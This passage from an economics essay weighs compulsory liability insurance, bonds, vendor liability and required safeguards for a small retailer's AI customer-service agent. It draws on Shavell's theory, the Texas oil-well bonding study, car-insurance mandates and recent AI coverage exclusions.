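The retailer would not choose to buy insurance. Suppose an insurer offered to pay all $350,000 of damages for a premium equal to its expected payout, and lowered the premium as the retailer's safeguards improved. The retailer would then spend $12,142 on safeguards, but its total cost would be $26,284 a year, compared with $15,889 without insurance. Most of the extra $10,395 would pay for losses that its customers now bear. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm in this position never buys insurance, and that a risk-averse one buys it only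 if its assets exceed some critical level.

A law could require the retailer to buy insurance. As with voluntary insurance, the effect on care would depend on whether the insurer can see how careful the retailer is. Each premium in the table equals the insurer's expected payout.

| Insurance | Spending on safeguards | Chance of a successful attack | What customers recover of their $350,000 | Total cost to everyone |
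|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,944 | 4.5% | $50,000 | $29,305 |
| $250,000 of liability cover, flat premium | $6,683 | 4.6% | $288,000 | $29,717 |
| $350,000 of liability cover, flat premium | $5,746 | 5.2% | $350,000 | $31,566 |
| $350,000 of liability cover, premium falls with care | $12,142 | 2.8% | $350,000 | $26,284 |
| Cover for the retailer's own losses too, flat premium, $10,000 deductible | $0 | 20% | $350,000 | $100,000 |

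Care falls slightly in the second row because the retailer has already paid an $11,500 premium and has that much less left to lose. The policy doesn't shield it from anything, since an attack would still bankrupt it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calls this effect premium-related moral hazard.

A mandate with a flat premium therefore mainly compensates victims. If it covers only harm to others, it slightly weakens the retailer's incentive to take care, because the retailer still has $150,000 of its own to lose, but the incentive falls sharply if the mandate leads firms to insure their own losses too. Insurance makes the retailer safer than it would be uninsured only if the premium or a policy condition depends on verified safeguards.

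### Minimum assets, vendors and required safeguards

A regulator could instead require every deployer to hold a minimum amount of assets, or to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside to pay claims. Under negligence, a minimum of $215,000 would be enough to make the retailer meet the standard, and the owner could comply by leaving another $15,000 in the business. Under strict liability, the minimum would have to be $500,000 to bring about full care, and the retailer doesn't have that much. If its agent saves it $60,000 a year, barring the agent would waste about $30,700 a year, because even with imperfect care the agent's total cost to everyone is only $29,305 a year. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. Compulsory insurance is better than a minimum if insurers can observe care. If they can't, either may be better, because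 a minimum keeps out the poorest firms without weakening anyone else's care.

Another remedy is to make the vendor or the developer pay whatever the deployer cannot. If the vendor owed the unpaid $300,000, it would expect to pay $13,416 a year at the retailer's present level of care and $8,485 at full care. Full care would leave the retailer $1,910 worse off, so the vendor could cut its price by $2,000 in return for full care and still gain about $2,900. A vendor has an advantage over an insurer because it can see many of the settings in its own product. Shavell warns that this remedy improves care directly only when the party that pays can observe the deployer's care. Other economists have found that firms may hold less capital to avoid such liability, and a vendor could have as little capital as its clients.

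The law could also require certain safeguards. Suppose it limited a customer-service agent to seeing the orders of the customer it is talking to, and this cut other people's losses from $350,000 to $45,000. The total damage from an attack would be $195,000, which the retailer can pay. The retailer would no longer be judgment-proof, and its own best budget of $6,832 would also be the best for everyone. The total cost would be $15,664 a year, much lower than under any insurance arrangement. Shavell objects that a regulator has to know which safeguards to require, and that a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the remaining harm. Both problems are smaller for a refund agent, whose most useful limits are easy to name, than for an agent with open-ended work.

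### What happened to oil producers

The closest precedent for a mandate on small firms comes from Texas. Oil and gas producers there could go bankrupt and leave wells unplugged, so a 2001 law required them to hold bonds or similar guarantees. The amounts were modest, such as $25,000 for a firm with one to ten wells, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effects of the bond requirement. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, Boomhower could compare firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that did not yet. According to the online appendix, 14.9% of producers left the industry that year, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after.

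| Size of producer | Left in the year before | Left in the year of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%. The number of wells that departing firms abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to drilling activity, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison.

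The price of a bond depended on the risk, which insurers judged by the driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety history, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study. The small drillers with the worst records left the market, and production moved to larger firms that followed the rules. Some of the high-cost production that disappeared may have cost society more than it was worth.

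The Texas result is less encouraging for AI because anyone can check whether a well has been plugged, and the regulator had years of violations on file, whereas an insurer knows little about a shop's agent. The improvement in violations and blowouts is also measured from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Firms may have been cleaning up to get a better price, but the improvement may have had another cause.

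A firm of the retailer's size probably wouldn't have been among the producers that quit. Producers with more than about $1 million in yearly revenue were in the largest fifth, and the retailer sells $5 million of goods, though on thin margins. A one-person shop with an off-the-shelf agent is closer to the producers that quit.

Firms also find ways around such rules. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that US firms often transfer wells that earn little, and that these wells are especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms. Transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. A deployer could similarly put its agent in a separate company that owns almost nothing.

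### What happened to drivers and petrol stations

The evidence from compulsory car insurance is less favourable. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers US states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them introduced it. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, so about four in five uninsured drivers stayed uninsured. Checking insurance when people registered a car cut the share by another 1.7 points.

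Cohen and Dehejia then estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point by which the laws cut the share of uninsured drivers, which they attribute to moral hazard. However, they found no clear change in deaths from the laws overall. They suggest this is because drivers who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, drove more carefully. The 2% estimate is therefore less secure than the finding that the laws reduced uninsured driving. *On the Road Again*, a study of US states from 1982 to 2006, found that deaths were higher where states raised the minimum amount of cover, which is also consistent with moral hazard.

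Because these studies are about drivers, they can't show whether a mandate would close small businesses. They do fit Shavell's theory, under which compulsory insurance is expected to reduce care when insurers can't observe how their customers behave, as was true of car insurers at the time.

Private insurance reduced leaks from underground fuel tanks, where insurers could see the risk, by more than 20%. That figure does not measure how many small stations closed.

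An insurer could check an AI agent's refund cap or its limit on data access as easily as the age of a storage tank, though either setting could change after the inspection. It would be harder to check whether anyone reads the agent's logs, just as it is hard to check whether a driver is careful.

### What cover a small deployer can buy

Until recently, the retailer might have been covered for AI losses without knowing it. Insurers call this silent coverage: an old policy pays for AI losses only because it doesn't exclude them. Affirmative coverage explicitly includes them. Trout and colleagues report that most of the AI risk insurers now carry is silent and unpriced.

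In January 2026 ISO, the company that drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. The wording is broad. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the main form excludes harm "arising out of" any trained system that can create content or responses, which describes the retailer's agent.

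Insurers are preparing to use these forms, though not all have adopted them. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI damage, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer's unproven accusation that AI was used could remove cover. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI damage but said it had no current plan to do so.

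The retailer would feel these exclusions unevenly:

- If a jailbroken agent gave dangerous advice and a customer was hurt, the claim would normally fall under general liability, where the new exclusions apply.
- A leak of customer data belongs under a separate cyber policy. CSIS reports that cover for privacy and security breaches involving AI is still available there, although some insurers now cap AI losses at a small part of the policy's limit.
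- Undeserved refunds are a loss of money, which requires a crime policy. Most businesses don't have one.

CSIS reproduces an analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, of whether eight kinds of business insurance policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, insurers cover 13, cover nine with limits and exclude 90.

Specialist sellers offer affirmative cover. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask about a client's AI governance before agreeing to cover it, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The highest limits are $25 million to $50 million per client, at least 50 times what the retailer needs. A small shop is more likely to struggle with the cost of an assessment. Prices are hard to find in public, so the retailer would have to ask a broker.

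### Whether a mandate can work when cover is scarce

A mandate could help the insurance market by preventing adverse selection, in which the riskiest firms are the keenest to buy. Suppose 100 careful shops each cost an insurer $2,000 a year in claims, 100 careless shops each cost $10,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It must charge every shop $6,000 to cover claims. The careful shops find this too expensive and leave, and the price for the rest rises to $10,000. A mandate would keep the careful shops in the market and the price at $6,000, although they would then be paying for the careless ones.

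But small firms can't buy required insurance if nobody sells it to them. Soon after Texas's bond rule took effect, the Texas House Research Organization recorded supporters of a 2003 bill to relax it arguing that many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) describes a family firm, M&K Oil, that tried several times to buy a bond, failed, and had to put up the full amount in cash. The retailer could not put up $500,000. In such a market, insurers' reluctance would keep some small firms from using AI, even careful ones.

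US states make insurers share the drivers whom none of them wants to cover. A state could do the same for deployers, but insurers would then be covering firms they had judged unsafe or had not examined, probably at a price that did not depend on how careful the firm was. Trout and colleagues think that limits for affirmative cover could reach the billions by 2030 if insurers first pool their incident data and agree on standards and tests. They suggest that regulators set a date for ending silent coverage, which would make insurers decide what they cover without requiring anyone to buy insurance.

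The best-known proposals for compulsory AI insurance are aimed at developers. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Gabriel Weil's proposal also covers developers. CSIS replies that the US nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors, which a single agency monitors at known sites. Small deployers fit that model even less well than developers do. CSIS recommends four measures, none of them a mandate, starting with a national database of AI incidents to help insurers set prices.

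In 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to make insurance compulsory for operators of high-risk AI systems, including those that only deploy them. This came closer to the retailer's case, although a refund agent would probably not have counted as high-risk. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive left the idea for a later review, and the Commission eventually withdrew the proposal. California already requires companies that test driverless cars there to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

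### The case against a mandate

For a firm like the retailer, the possible gain is small. Verified compulsory cover would reduce the total annual cost to everyone by $3,021, from $29,305 to $26,284. To give the insurer a 20% margin, the premium would have to be about $12,400, of which the margin is $2,475. One $5,000 audit a year would more than cancel the remaining $546. With the more realistic 9% chance of an attack that costs the retailer $116,000, and the same $350,000 of harm to others, the gain before any of these expenses is $1,663.

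The gain from full care rises quickly as firms get poorer. For a shop with $50,000, full care would be worth $20,909 a year to society as a whole. If a mandate is justified, it is for firms whose agents could do many times more harm than the firm could pay for. A rule based on the number of employees could exempt a two-person firm whose agent handles thousands of medical records, while covering a 50-person shop with a question-answering bot.

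Compensating victims is a reason to require insurance even if it doesn't make deployers more careful, but doing so through the courts is expensive. Shavell cites a survey in which victims received 42% of what defendants in the US paid out. Under the verified policy, the retailer's customers would receive an extra $7,700 a year on average, and at that rate getting it to them would cost about $18,200 in total. Shavell also doubts that insurance requirements are useful when the victims are a firm's own customers, because customers who know the risk can shop elsewhere. That argument is weaker here because the retailer's customers can't see how well it guards its agent.

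Small firms might leave the market, as the Texas producers did. This isn't always a loss, because some agents are not worth running even with full care. But a mandate with flat premiums would also drive out some agents that are worth running.

A mandate also encourages box-ticking. A shop that must show a certificate of insurance will look for the cheapest one, and an insurer with thousands of tiny clients is likely to rely on forms that clients fill in themselves, as most cyber underwriters have done. The retailer would then answer the questions, pay a flat premium and cut its spending on safeguards from $6,944 to $5,746.

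Finally, some losses would fall on the wrong firm. If a vendor could cheaply fix a flaw that affects its 500 client shops, making each shop insure against it does nothing to get it fixed. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But if the vendor's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, that limit also binds the insurer, which could recover at most $6,000 of a $350,000 claim.

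The vendor could avoid much of this by buying one policy for all 500 shops. The insurer would test one product instead of questioning 500 owners, and the vendor would pay a higher premium until it fixed the flaw. Each shop would still need limits on refunds and data access, which the vendor could switch on by default and report to the insurer. The insurer would have to hold enough capital to cover a flaw that affected every shop at once, or cap its annual payouts.
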